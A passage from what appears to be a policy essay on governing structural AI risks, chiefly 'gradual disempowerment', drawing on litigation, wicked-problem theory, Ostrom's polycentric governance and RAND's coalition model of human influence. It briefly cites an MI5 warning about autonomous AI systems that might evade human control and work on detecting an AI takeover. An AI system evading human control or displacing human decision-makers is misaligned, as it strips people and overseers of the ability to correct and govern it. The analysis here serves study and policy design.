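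To sue in US federal court, a plaintiff must also have *standing*, which means showing a concrete injury of their own that is traceable to the defendant and that the court could remedy. Courts normally leave grievances shared by the whole public to the legislature. The complaint that elections matter less because the state no longer needs its citizens is a grievance of this kind.

Climate lawsuits have already tested these rules. The Alaskan village of Kivalina sued about two dozen energy companies because melting sea ice was exposing it to erosion. A federal court dismissed the case in 2009, partly because the village couldn't trace its losses to those companies' emissions rather than anyone else's. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2012 for a different reason, that federal clean-air law had displaced the claim. Kivalina at least had a measurable injury, whereas a worker whose employer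 closes because AI-run competitors are cheaper may not have suffered a legal wrong, since the law generally allows firms to take each other's customers.

*The Digital Gorilla* makes a related criticism of laws that treat AI harms as violations of individual rights. Remedies that start from one person's claim make it hard to contest how AI systems reorganise public debate or concentrate power over data.

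Courts can do more when many people's injuries come from the same system. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that it screened him out because of his race, age and disabilities. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him sue Workday itself, on the theory that it acts as an agent of the employers who use its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period at issue.

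These rulings matter because they allow claims against a shared supplier for an alleged harm spread across many employers, each of which might have missed the pattern. If enough employers delegate screening to the same supplier, it becomes easier to hold responsible than they are. The rulings don't establish that the software discriminates, which Workday denies. The case also depends on an existing law against age discrimination, and no comparable law forbids automating the jobs that applicants might have held in the future.

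Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement to prove causation. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy couldn't prove which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. This approach works less well for AI because AI models, unlike the pills, aren't interchangeable. Legislatures could ease the burden of proof instead. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts presume a causal link in some AI cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

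### Matching actors to mechanisms

Actors that can bind all competitors to the same rules are usually best placed to address racing and concentration. When public bodies delegate decisions to AI, they are best placed to act themselves, because they can stop delegating without losing customers. None of the five actors is well placed to address labour displacement. Deployers choose how fast it happens in each workplace, but only a legislature can change the tax and welfare rules that determine how much workers lose overall.

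All of this authority is national or regional. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of every relevant frontier developer, and that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. It names no body that could compel countries to do this, because none exists. A treaty could create one, but it would bind only the states that join.

| Mechanism | Actor best placed | What it can do | Where no one has authority |
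|---|---|---|---|
| Racing between developers | Regulators | Set and audit the same duties for all large developers | No one can impose those duties on developers in a rival state |
| Labour displacement | Deployers in each workplace; legislatures for the total effect | Keep human roles; change taxes and support for workers | No one decides how much work the economy as a whole hands to AI, and companies can move to states with looser rules |
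| Market concentration | Competition authorities, with courts | Block mergers and ban exclusive deals | No authority can make another state restrain a company it regards as a national champion |
| Delegation of public decisions | Public bodies as deployers | Keep reviewers with the time and power to overrule a system, and contracts they can leave | No one can stop a rival state from automating its administration or army and so putting pressure on others |

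## Wicked problems and polycentric governance

Matching each mechanism to the actor best placed to deal with it assumes that people agree on what the problem is and that one actor should take the lead. Two ideas from the study of government give reason to doubt these assumptions. Some problems may be *wicked*, meaning that they have no agreed definition and no final solution. *Polycentric governance*, in which many partly independent decision-makers take account of one another, may sometimes work better than a single authority.

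### Ten properties of a wicked problem

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, set out the idea of wicked problems in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They contrasted these with "tame" problems, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, where everyone knows what counts as an answer. Street crime is one of their examples of a wicked problem. Some people blame it on too few police, others on too many guns or too little opportunity, and each explanation leads to a different remedy.

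They listed ten properties. The table applies them to two structural risks: companies testing self-driving cars with only one operator, as Uber did, and gradual disempowerment.

| Property | One operator per test car | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| No definitive formulation | No: one person can't reliably watch both road and software | Yes: the main loss could be income, political power or culture |
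| No point at which the work is finished | Mostly no: a second operator is a clear end point | Yes: no agreed level of human influence is enough |
| Answers are better or worse, not true or false | Partly: people can count crashes but disagree about how many are acceptable | Yes |
| No immediate or final test of a remedy | Mostly no: test records show whether operators pay attention | Yes: effects could take decades to appear |
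| Every attempt has lasting consequences | No: a regulator can drop the rule | Partly: a government can repeal a tax but may not recover lost expertise |
| No complete list of possible remedies | Partly | Yes |
| Essentially unique | No: aviation and rail have similar problems | Partly: oil states are an imperfect comparison |
| A symptom of another problem | Yes: pressure to test more cars | Yes: competition between companies and between states |
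| The explanation chosen determines the remedy | Yes: blame the operator, the software or the bonuses | Yes |
| Planners have no right to be wrong | Yes: people can die | Yes |

A risk can therefore be structural and still be fairly tame. Replacing the distracted operator wouldn't have made Uber's testing much safer, but the remedy was simple.

The fifth property matters most for choosing what to do, because it determines whether people can learn from mistakes. Rittel and Webber pointed out that a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then easily remove it. A benefits agency can try AI assessments in one office and go back to human ones if they go badly, provided it has kept the staff who know how to do the work. Dismissing them all makes the agency's problem more wicked, because the change becomes harder to undo.

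### When time is short and the culprits are in charge

In *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012) identify four features that make climate change even harder to solve: time is running out, those trying to solve the problem also cause it, central authority is weak or missing, and governments give irrationally little weight to the future.

The second feature fits AI well. Anthropic, for example, campaigns for regulation while building the kind of models it wants governments to regulate. The third feature fits rivalry between states much better than competition within one country.

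It is less certain that time is running out. Levin and colleagues contrast climate change with American health care, where reformers failed in 1993 but could try again under President Obama. Greenhouse gases keep accumulating between attempts. Gradual disempowerment might also become irreversible, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, but nobody can estimate a deadline for it as climate scientists can for a given amount of warming. The spread of AI also depends on human decisions throughout, whereas the atmosphere's response to emissions does not.

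The fourth feature involves a cycle in which governments promise to act later, then back out when the date approaches and the immediate costs look large again. Anthropic similarly weakened its promise to pause as its models became more capable. But it blamed its rivals' behaviour, and a company can reasonably respond to competition without undervaluing the future.

To break the cycle, Levin and colleagues recommend policies that bind later decision-makers. They want policymakers to consider whether a measure is immediately hard to reverse, whether the people it covers will support it more over time, and whether it will spread to others. They treat the last two as essential and the first as merely useful. Their example is the provision in Obama's health reform that let young people stay on their parents' insurance until 26, which immediately created a group with a reason to defend it. They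 distrust sudden, comprehensive policies, which often fail to win support or are derailed by the disruption they cause.

For the hypothetical AI dividend, this would mean starting with a modest payment and letting its supporters multiply. Alaska offers a partial test, because it has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after falling oil prices left the state short of money, the governor vetoed about half of the payment, and Alaska's supreme court later upheld the veto. The dividend survived, as Levin and colleagues would expect, but its supporters couldn't protect its size even though they could still vote.

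### A matter of degree

Probably few problems are fully wicked. Peters and Tarpey (2019) surveyed policy experts, who saw few problems, if any, as having all the attributes of a wicked problem. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, distinguish between types of problem and match kinds of collaboration to them. They think "solving" the hardest problems is an impossible and perhaps unnecessary standard, and would rather measure progress. Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject the concept altogether, arguing that policy researchers had better accounts of public problems before 1973.

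Calling a problem wicked can also excuse inaction. If a problem has no solution, nobody can blame a minister for failing to solve it, and a researcher can stop at the diagnosis and still seem to have finished the work. But most of the ten properties of wicked problems are reasons to work differently. For example, if there is no final test of a remedy for gradual disempowerment, its designers need intermediate indicators, such as how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendations.

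ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) describes a more recent framework by Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco that replaces the single label "wicked" with two scales. One measures how complex a system is, and the other measures how far the people involved differ in values, knowledge and power. Complexity calls for analysis and adaptation, while these differences call for trust, legitimacy and a fair process.

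Predicting how AI automation will affect tax revenue is mainly a problem of complexity, so a better economic model would help. Persuading two rival states to pause AI development is largely a problem of diverging interests, and a better model might not help them agree. Gradual disempowerment involves both high complexity and strongly diverging interests, so research alone is unlikely to be enough.

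### Small wins

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick thought that people often describe social problems on a scale that leaves them unable to act. In his 1984 article *Small Wins*, he argued that calling a problem enormous raises stress, and that highly stressed people fall back on familiar responses when they need new ones. He recommended pursuing *small wins* instead, meaning concrete, completed results of moderate importance. Each can attract allies and reveal unnoticed obstacles.

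William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, had a mandate to clean up the whole environment. He began with water pollution because he had found an 80-year-old law that let him sue cities. On the agency's first day he announced five lawsuits against major cities, and Weick credits this with starting a long series of successes.

Weick picked such cases to illustrate his idea, so they can't show how often small wins lead to larger ones. Two of them also suggest limits. At four of five DuPont rayon plants, minor changes produced at least 79% of the cost savings from new techniques. But these changes almost stopped 10 to 15 years after a major change, so they may have depended on it. The Pittsburgh Steelers, an American football team, won 59 of 60 games against teams with losing records, but only 29 of 55 against teams with winning ones. Weick concludes that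 they became great by reliably winning easy games. In AI governance, a race between powerful states is a hard problem, and success on easier problems is little evidence of how it will turn out.

In *Small wins for grand challenges*, Bours, Wanzenböck and Frenken similarly found that local successes in regional innovation policy reinforced each other but were generally too weak to transform established practices, because they received limited policy support.

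*A small wins framework to overcome the evaluation paradox* (Termeer and Dewulf, 2019) proposes evaluating whether small wins build on each other. Evaluators identify and value the wins, check whether the mechanisms that could turn them into larger change are working, and feed the results back into policy. By this standard, Uber's decision to put a second operator back in its cars was a real improvement, but it did not lead to larger change because no federal requirement for other companies followed. State transparency laws have done better, since Illinois added audits to the requirements already in place in California and New York.

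### From city services to shared fisheries

The state laws also illustrate how several governments can work on the same problem without a common superior directing them. The theory behind this began with a dispute about American cities. Many reformers thought a metropolitan area divided among dozens of local governments was chaotic and needed one government. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren argued that formally independent governments could work as a system if they competed, made contracts with one another and had some way to settle conflicts. The city of Lakewood, for example, bought services from Los Angeles County instead of producing them itself.

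Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist married to Vincent Ostrom, tested part of this theory on policing. In her 2009 Nobel lecture, she reported that her group found no case where a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods on several indicators.

She is better known for her work on commons, shared resources such as fisheries and pastures that people can ruin by overuse. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that managed commons for long periods without privatising them or handing control to the state. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for named fishing sites and moved along by one site each day. Anyone who took a better spot was likely to meet the person entitled to it, so monitoring took very little effort.

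From such cases Ostrom derived eight design principles:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say in the rules for those who must follow them
- monitoring by the users or people accountable to them
- sanctions that start small and increase
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- outside authorities that respect the users' right to organise
- nested levels of governance for larger systems

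### Which principles hold for AI

Developers of the most advanced models form a group with *clear boundaries*, because few companies can afford to train such models. Illinois can therefore use computing power and revenue to define which companies have the heaviest duties. The boundary disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify it. Gradual disempowerment has no clear boundary, because almost every employer and public office contributes to it.

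*Monitoring* is harder for AI developers than for the fishers at Alanya. A developer can see what its rivals release and perhaps how large their data centres are, but not what they are training or which tests they skipped. Audits can supply some of this information, but they cost much more than noticing a boat in the wrong place, and rival states may refuse to admit the auditors.

*Graduated sanctions* suit late incident reports and incomplete disclosures, which may be honest mistakes, but not errors that could cause a catastrophe the first time. The higher penalties also have to be large enough to deter developers. California's law allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer earning more than $500 million.

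*Nested levels* are only partly in place. Companies have internal policies, states have laws and the EU has its AI Act, but no global authority connects them. In the United States, the levels also conflict. President Trump's task force to challenge state AI laws in court goes against the principle that higher authorities should leave room for others to organise, although a national government may have good reasons for uniform rules.

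The fit is thus decent for a small group of developers in one country, weaker between states, and poor for the economy as a whole. AI risk also differs from the resources Ostrom studied. Fishers who overfish can see their own catches fall, while a company that replaces its staff may become richer.

### What field studies found

The evidence for Ostrom's principles is fairly strong for local resources. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found the principles well supported, though they recommended splitting three of them in two. Clark Gibson, John Williams and Elinor Ostrom compared 178 groups of forest users in *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (2005) and found that regular monitoring and sanctioning were strongly associated with better forest conditions. Enforcement may not have caused the difference, since people may also take more trouble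 to guard a forest that is in good condition.

Ostrom argued in 2009 that waiting for a single global climate treaty would waste time, because cities, companies and states could start cutting emissions and learn from each other. Many would also benefit directly, such as from cleaner air. She acknowledged the risks of free riding, inconsistent policies, and polluters moving to places with weaker rules.

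Polycentric climate governance has had mixed results. Angel Hsu and colleagues reported in 2020 that about 60% of more than 1,000 European cities were on track for their 2020 emissions targets. The cities had volunteered and chosen their own targets, so this is weak evidence of what reluctant cities would do. Katharina Michaelowa and Axel Michaelowa (2017) checked 109 cross-border climate initiatives for emissions targets, incentives, a baseline and monitoring. About half had none, and fewer than 15% had three or more.

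A carbon cap in the north-eastern United States illustrates the danger of displacement. Several states there set a shared limit on carbon emissions from electricity. Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff (2018) found that coal-fired generation fell in those states but gas-fired generation rose in neighbouring Pennsylvania and Ohio, which had not joined. The policy still helped, since gas emits less carbon than coal, but the increased generation outside the agreement offset part of the benefit.

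### Learning from many, or failing with one

Supporters of polycentric governance expect it to help most when nobody knows which policy will work. AI governance has some examples of organizations learning from each other. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, and in 2025 government AI institutes from several countries tested AI agents together to compare testing methods.

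Research on complex systems gives further support. In *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025), Noam Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen argue that AI's feedback loops and cascading failures make its effects deeply uncertain. They recommend early measures that governments can scale up, institutions that adapt, and risk thresholds that trigger a regulatory response. The first two suit a system with many centres, but thresholds are harder to apply, as Anthropic found when it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed one. The independent boards that *The Digital Gorilla* proposes for emergency AI systems would also divide authority, though to restrain the state rather than help it learn.

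The opposing argument is that learning doesn't help if one careless actor can cause the harm alone. Suppose ten developers each have a 95% chance of being careful, independently of the others. If each contributes a tenth of the harm, they avoid 95% of it on average. But if a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe, all ten must be careful to rule it out, and the chance of that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

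Economists call this a *weakest-link* problem. Such problems can sometimes be solved. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett discusses the eradication of smallpox, which could have failed if a single country had kept harbouring the disease. Richer countries therefore had a reason to help poorer ones eliminate it, and the last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. But Somalia also gained from eradication, whereas a developer or state that breaks an AI agreement may gain from breaking it. Help with vaccination has no obvious equivalent in that case, unless the other parties can make complying more attractive than breaking the agreement.

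A central authority would not automatically fix this. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp warn that a single international body could be slow and brittle, and that strict rules might discourage countries from joining. They also recognise that when there are many bodies, countries can shop around for the one that suits them. If the most reckless state does not join a central body, it remains the weakest link.

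The dispute therefore depends largely on how the harm accumulates. Releasing a dangerous model is close to a weakest-link problem, so it needs common minimum rules for every capable developer. Delegating public decisions to AI is closer to an additive problem, because each agency that keeps competent human reviewers preserves some human influence whatever the others do. Uncoordinated local action may therefore do more against gradual disempowerment than the problem's scale suggests, but it will last only if it doesn't put those who take it at a competitive disadvantage.

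### How the criteria change

These ideas change the six criteria for a tractable intervention. An intervention on a wicked problem must still be an action that outsiders can check, but it doesn't have to fully solve the problem. An annual audit can be worthwhile even if nobody can say when AI development will be safe enough. Since the definition of the problem may also change, whoever runs the audit should be able to revise what it covers.

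The work on super wicked problems adds lasting support as a criterion for choosing measures. A measure that is easy to pass today may still be a poor choice if the people who benefit from it will be too few or too weak to defend it later. Similarly, a small win is worth more than its direct effect only if it makes the next one easier.

Polycentric governance changes the first criterion most. An intervention doesn't need one decision-maker for the whole problem, as long as each part has someone with the authority to act. It then matters more whether the intervention helps without full participation, and assessors also have to estimate how much damage the least careful actor could still do. If that actor could undo everything, adding another willing participant achieves little. In the example above, if nine developers became certain to be careful but the tenth's chance of being careful dropped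 from 95% to 50%, the chance that all ten are careful would fall from about 60% to 50%.

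## Whether naming a structural risk is itself an intervention

People have to know about a risk before they can volunteer to reduce it. So researchers criticized for only describing structural risks could reply that describing a risk may itself reduce it.

Publishing a description of a risk is an action by an identifiable person, but it is an intervention only if it changes the mechanism that produces the risk. The strong version of the claim that naming a risk is an intervention is that describing a risk can reduce it, even if the person describing it proposes nothing. A weaker version, that a description helps once somebody else has a proposal, is hard to deny but doesn't answer the complaint.

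A description might work by putting a problem on the political agenda, slowly changing what officials take for granted, giving people a common term, or altering the behaviour it predicts.

### Reaching the agenda

The political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews in Washington in the late 1970s to find out why governments take up some issues and ignore others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he distinguished three largely independent "streams". The problem stream consists of conditions that people think the government should do something about. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists develop, often years before there is demand for them. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Major change is most likely when a "policy window" opens, for example after a disaster or an election, and somebody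 brings the three streams together.

Naming a risk can lead people to see a condition they put up with as a problem to be solved. But Kingdon also found that an issue is much more likely to reach a decision if it comes with a workable proposal, which counts against the strong claim that naming a risk is itself an intervention.

The British House of Lords debated AI risk twice in January 2026. According to the House of Lords Library, the question for the first debate quoted a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. The second debate was on a proposal for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Lord Hunt, who had asked for the debate, thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support. A warning and a proposal were thus enough to get peers to discuss AI risk, though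 they remained a long way from securing a moratorium.

Gradual disempowerment is poorly suited to this route because it may never produce a striking event. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes one such event, a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon that brought experts' estimates of extinction risk to the attention of lawmakers and millions of other people. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions' tendency to follow whatever is most salient would be the main cause of disempowerment. Human deliberation would look slow and expensive, so institutions would delegate more to AI, and people would lose the ability to object. This is speculation about future institutions, but institutions already tend to neglect slow problems.

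### What officials take for granted

Carol Weiss, who helped popularise theories of change, thought research rarely determines a particular decision. In a 1977 article she described a more common effect, which she called "enlightenment". Ideas from research gradually enter officials' thinking and change which questions they ask, often without anyone remembering the original study.

Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas (1980) asked 155 senior decision-makers in mental health to rate real research reports. The decision-makers found reports useful if they suggested feasible action, but also if they challenged existing policy. Officials can therefore find a description useful even if it makes no recommendation, although rating a report as useful is much easier than acting on it. Weiss also warned that ideas that spread this way can become distorted and lead to "endarkenment".

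Field experiments provide better evidence about action. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, they told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. Some mayors evidently lacked only the information. But the letters were cheap, and the mayors had the power to send them and knew from the research exactly what to do.

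DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials of changes to how they communicated with residents. The cities adopted the tested change after only 27% of the trials. The strength of the evidence did little to predict adoption, which depended most on whether the trial had modified a communication the city already used. The cities had run the trials themselves, so ignorance of the results is a poor explanation for the other 73%.

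### A term people can act on

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a case in which the lack of a concept did harm. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted name for what had happened and said she had left for personal reasons. The authorities rejected her claim. In 1975, women organising in response chose the term "sexual harassment". In 1986, the US Supreme Court accepted that a sexually hostile workplace could amount to illegal discrimination.

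The term helped women recognise that they had a common problem and helped lawyers argue that it was discrimination. But Congress had already banned sex discrimination at work in 1964, and people still had to organise and bring lawsuits for years. The name was valuable largely because it connected the harm to a ban that courts could already enforce.

A name can also affect whether people cooperate. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had students play a prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". About two thirds cooperated under the first name and about one third under the second. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found a similar effect, but it disappeared when the players moved one after the other. They concluded that the name changed what people expected others to do, rather than how much they wanted to cooperate.

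If that is right, a shared description could be enough to resolve a trust dilemma between developers. It would help less in the original two-developer game, where each developer does better by going fast whatever the other does.

### Predictions that change the outcome

The sociologist Robert K. Merton described a solvent bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. He called this a *self-fulfilling prophecy* in a 1948 essay of that name. A prediction can also be *self-defeating* if it leads people to prevent what it predicts. People who warn about structural risks hope their warnings will have this effect.

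In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), Donald MacKenzie reports a more complicated case from finance. The Black–Scholes model at first predicted prices poorly on the Chicago options exchange that opened in 1973. Traders then began to use price sheets based on the model, and prices moved closer to its predictions, although cheaper trading and other changes helped too. After the 1987 crash, the fit worsened again. MacKenzie suggests that a trading strategy derived from option theory may have contributed to the crash.

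Traders had a reason to act on the model, since they could profit by buying options that looked cheap and selling those that looked expensive. A forecast of gradual disempowerment gives companies a less helpful incentive, because a company that expects its rivals to replace their staff with AI may profit by doing so first. Voters who hear the same forecast may demand limits on automation. The forecast could therefore help cause the outcome it predicts or help prevent it, depending on whether companies or voters respond faster and have more power.

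### Race talk, fatalism and false comfort

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised a similar concern about the language of an AI race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they argued that this language could be dangerous even if there was no race, because it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make it harder for countries to talk to each other. They recommended presenting AI as a shared opportunity instead.

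The "missile gap" is a historical parallel. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had at most 25 launchers. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false belief was only one of several reasons for the build-up, but it made restraint politically harder.

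Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argued that American claims about a race with China to superintelligence went beyond the evidence and could help bring such a race about. That July, the US government published its AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*. In February 2026 David Krueger, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the main American argument against stopping was that China would build superintelligence anyway. He called this false, saying the supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated enough for governments to cut it off (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). A halt may therefore be technically possible, but rival governments might still not agree to one.

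It is hard to tell how much the language itself matters, because politicians may talk about a race to justify policies they already wanted. The experiments with the Wall Street Game show that a label can change behaviour, but the participants were students and trainee pilots, not governments. A developer convinced that it is losing may become less careful, if it behaves like the trailing participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Researchers who use races to explain structural risk therefore have some reason to say so when the evidence doesn't show that a race is under way.

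Naming a risk may also do harm by making people fatalistic. Social Europe's *The Five Stages of AI Grief* compares people's responses to AI with a patient's to a terminal diagnosis, although it insists that companies, employers and governments still have choices. Research on frightening messages is fairly reassuring. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 participants, and found that such messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. They identified no circumstances in which the messages backfired. The effect was larger when a message also told people they could do something effective about the danger.

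Much of that research concerns risks that individuals can reduce themselves, for example by getting a vaccine. Descriptions of gradual disempowerment usually give readers no comparable action to take, so they may have less effect.

Warnings might also distract people from other problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms.

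There is better evidence that a small remedy can create false comfort. In six experiments, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose to make green energy the default for households. This effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the default would achieve. A government that publishes an index of human influence over AI may similarly reduce the pressure for stronger measures if it exaggerates what the index can do.

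### Where "gradual disempowerment" has gone

The term has spread quickly among researchers since Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025. ICML 2025 accepted a version, and 80,000 Hours interviewed co-author David Duvenaud for its podcast. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) cites the concern as a reason to test whether AI assistants support people's ability to shape their own future, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects it to measurements of chatbot use. By August 2026 the idea was established enough to prompt a dedicated critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which objects that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

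RAND, a US policy research organisation, has done the most to make the concern measurable. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to model *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

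Suppose a panel of five officials decides benefit appeals by majority vote. Any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all of them human. If AI systems take over two seats, only one of the ten is still entirely human. If they take over three, they can decide every appeal by themselves.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people can lose influence. People can leave decision-making roles, AI systems can gain decision-making power, or AI systems can determine which options people see. The third, *agenda control*, is the hardest to notice. All five officials could keep their seats while an AI system decided which evidence and remedies reached them, and counting seats would not reveal the loss of influence.

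The researchers propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In the example, the minimal coalitions always have three members, so the problem would be clear from their composition but not from their size. The model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A small group of people could also fit that description, which is another reason to track composition.

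This work names some actors and actions, unlike the original warning. Policymakers could require a minimum number of people in high-stakes decisions, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could add the composition of coalitions to its measures of AI risk. This minimum would be easy to check but also easy to meet with people who approve whatever the AI recommends. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux suggests also tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. In June 2026, he and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits" that governments and companies could use for each new model.

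CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought the term to a much wider audience in October 2026. In it, Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks robots' capabilities, calls the risk "a civilization-scale problem" and says that many people feel powerless because solving it would take a whole-of-society effort. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that measurement isn't enough without action, and wants developers and deployers to build in "strategic friction", points where a person has to be involved.

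### Did anyone decide differently?

Duvenaud presented the diagnosis to Canadian MPs on 9 March 2026. According to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026), he told them that AI would permanently reduce workers' bargaining power and that governments would then become less responsive to citizens. He mainly asked the MPs to keep this in mind, which is close to what Weiss meant by enlightenment. He also said that the problem required global coordination and that "no one can unilaterally do much" to slow it.

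Another witness, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, brought a list of actions, including international talks and an immediate moratorium on the latest AI agents. When the MP Raquel Dancho asked Duvenaud to argue for a permanent task force that Tessari L'Allié's organisation had proposed, he replied that he hadn't thought much about it. The exchange shows how soon a legislator who accepts a diagnosis asks for something to do, though it is hardly a fair test of Duvenaud's views, since the proposal was somebody else's. Later in the hearing, Duvenaud said that nobody had yet come up with a plausible-sounding plan, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*.

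At the February hearing, the MP Michael Barrett asked Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute what could change the direction of AI development. Aguirre proposed that companies prove their products safe to an external authority before selling them, as drug companies do. This is a clear policy, but a safe and reliable product can still replace workers, so safety approval would address only part of gradual disempowerment.

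Canada's government published a national AI strategy that June. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a critic of the strategy, quotes its conclusion that Canadians "need to trust in its promise" for the country to thrive. The industry committee held its last hearing on 16 June, and Giuliani (2026) wrote that its report was due in the autumn. A lack of concepts was probably not the main obstacle. In February, Hemmadi (2026) had reported in *Canada's AI task force is split* that industry groups wanted light regulation while academics wanted the government to legislate immediately.

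Some policies resemble remedies for gradual disempowerment, such as the White House memorandum of April 2025, which requires human oversight of high-impact AI in federal agencies. "Gradual Disempowerment" appeared three months earlier, but it is very unlikely to have caused this requirement, because a Biden administration memorandum had already required similar oversight in March 2024.

So far, the concept has clearly changed only researchers' decisions about what to study, which count as progress in Dafoe's field-building model. There is no clear public example of a government or AI company changing a decision because of it. Less than two years is a short time for enlightenment to work, so this is weak evidence that naming the risk will never matter. It is stronger evidence against relying on naming the risk if there is little time to act.

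### Awareness as a goal

The best argument for raising awareness early is that it may be harder to do later. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that very fast AI progress, competition and people seeking power could erode the public's ability to understand what is happening and defend its interests. If so, a concept people learn now may help them more than a better one they learn later.

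Rose Hadshar makes a more specific case in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026). She uses "epistemic interventions" to mean tools that help people find out what is true, such as software that traces where a claim came from or checks a source's record. She notes that control of information has often mattered in coups and the decline of democracies. People who understand their own interests are less likely to vote for a leader who wants to remove limits on his power. Courts and legislatures are more likely to resist such a leader if the public sees what he is doing.

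She also considers these interventions unusually tractable. People can build the tools without waiting for legislation, and some would help even if only journalists or a few important decision-makers used them. She expects the interventions to fail for different reasons from measures that depend on governments or AI companies, so they would make the overall set of plans more robust.

Hadshar describes the post as a half-hour note that deliberately presents only the favourable case. Her claim about independence is the most doubtful. Building a tool doesn't require a friendly government, but if courts and legislatures have to act on what it reveals, it shares their weaknesses. She acknowledges that an executive might be powerful enough to ignore public opposition. Her argument is stronger for journalists and officials who already have some power and need better information.

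It also supports building tools more than publicising a term. One reader gave up on the post because it never defined "epistemic intervention". Hadshar apologised and pointed to a set of designs for such tools. A term meant to improve public understanding is of little use to people who can't tell what it refers to.

### When a name is enough

How much a name achieves depends on how often people act once they recognise the problem. Suppose a new name raises the chance that officials recognise a risk from 20% to 80%. If they act half the time once they recognise it, the chance of action rises from 10% to 40%. If they act only one time in twenty, it rises from 1% to 4%. In the second case, doubling the officials' willingness to act would raise the chance of action to 8%, while making recognition certain would raise it only to 5%.

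Naming a structural risk therefore counts as an intervention when someone already has the ability and a reason to respond, and lacks only the concept. The Brazilian mayors nearly fit this description, although they also received a ready-made action. The head of a benefits agency might fit too, if she has never considered that replacing experienced staff with AI could be impossible to reverse. Once she understands this, she can use her authority to keep some of them. When a company already knows it is weakening human control but expects to lose its customers if it stops, its incentives need to change.

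## How financial regulation turned systemic-risk analysis into instruments after 2008

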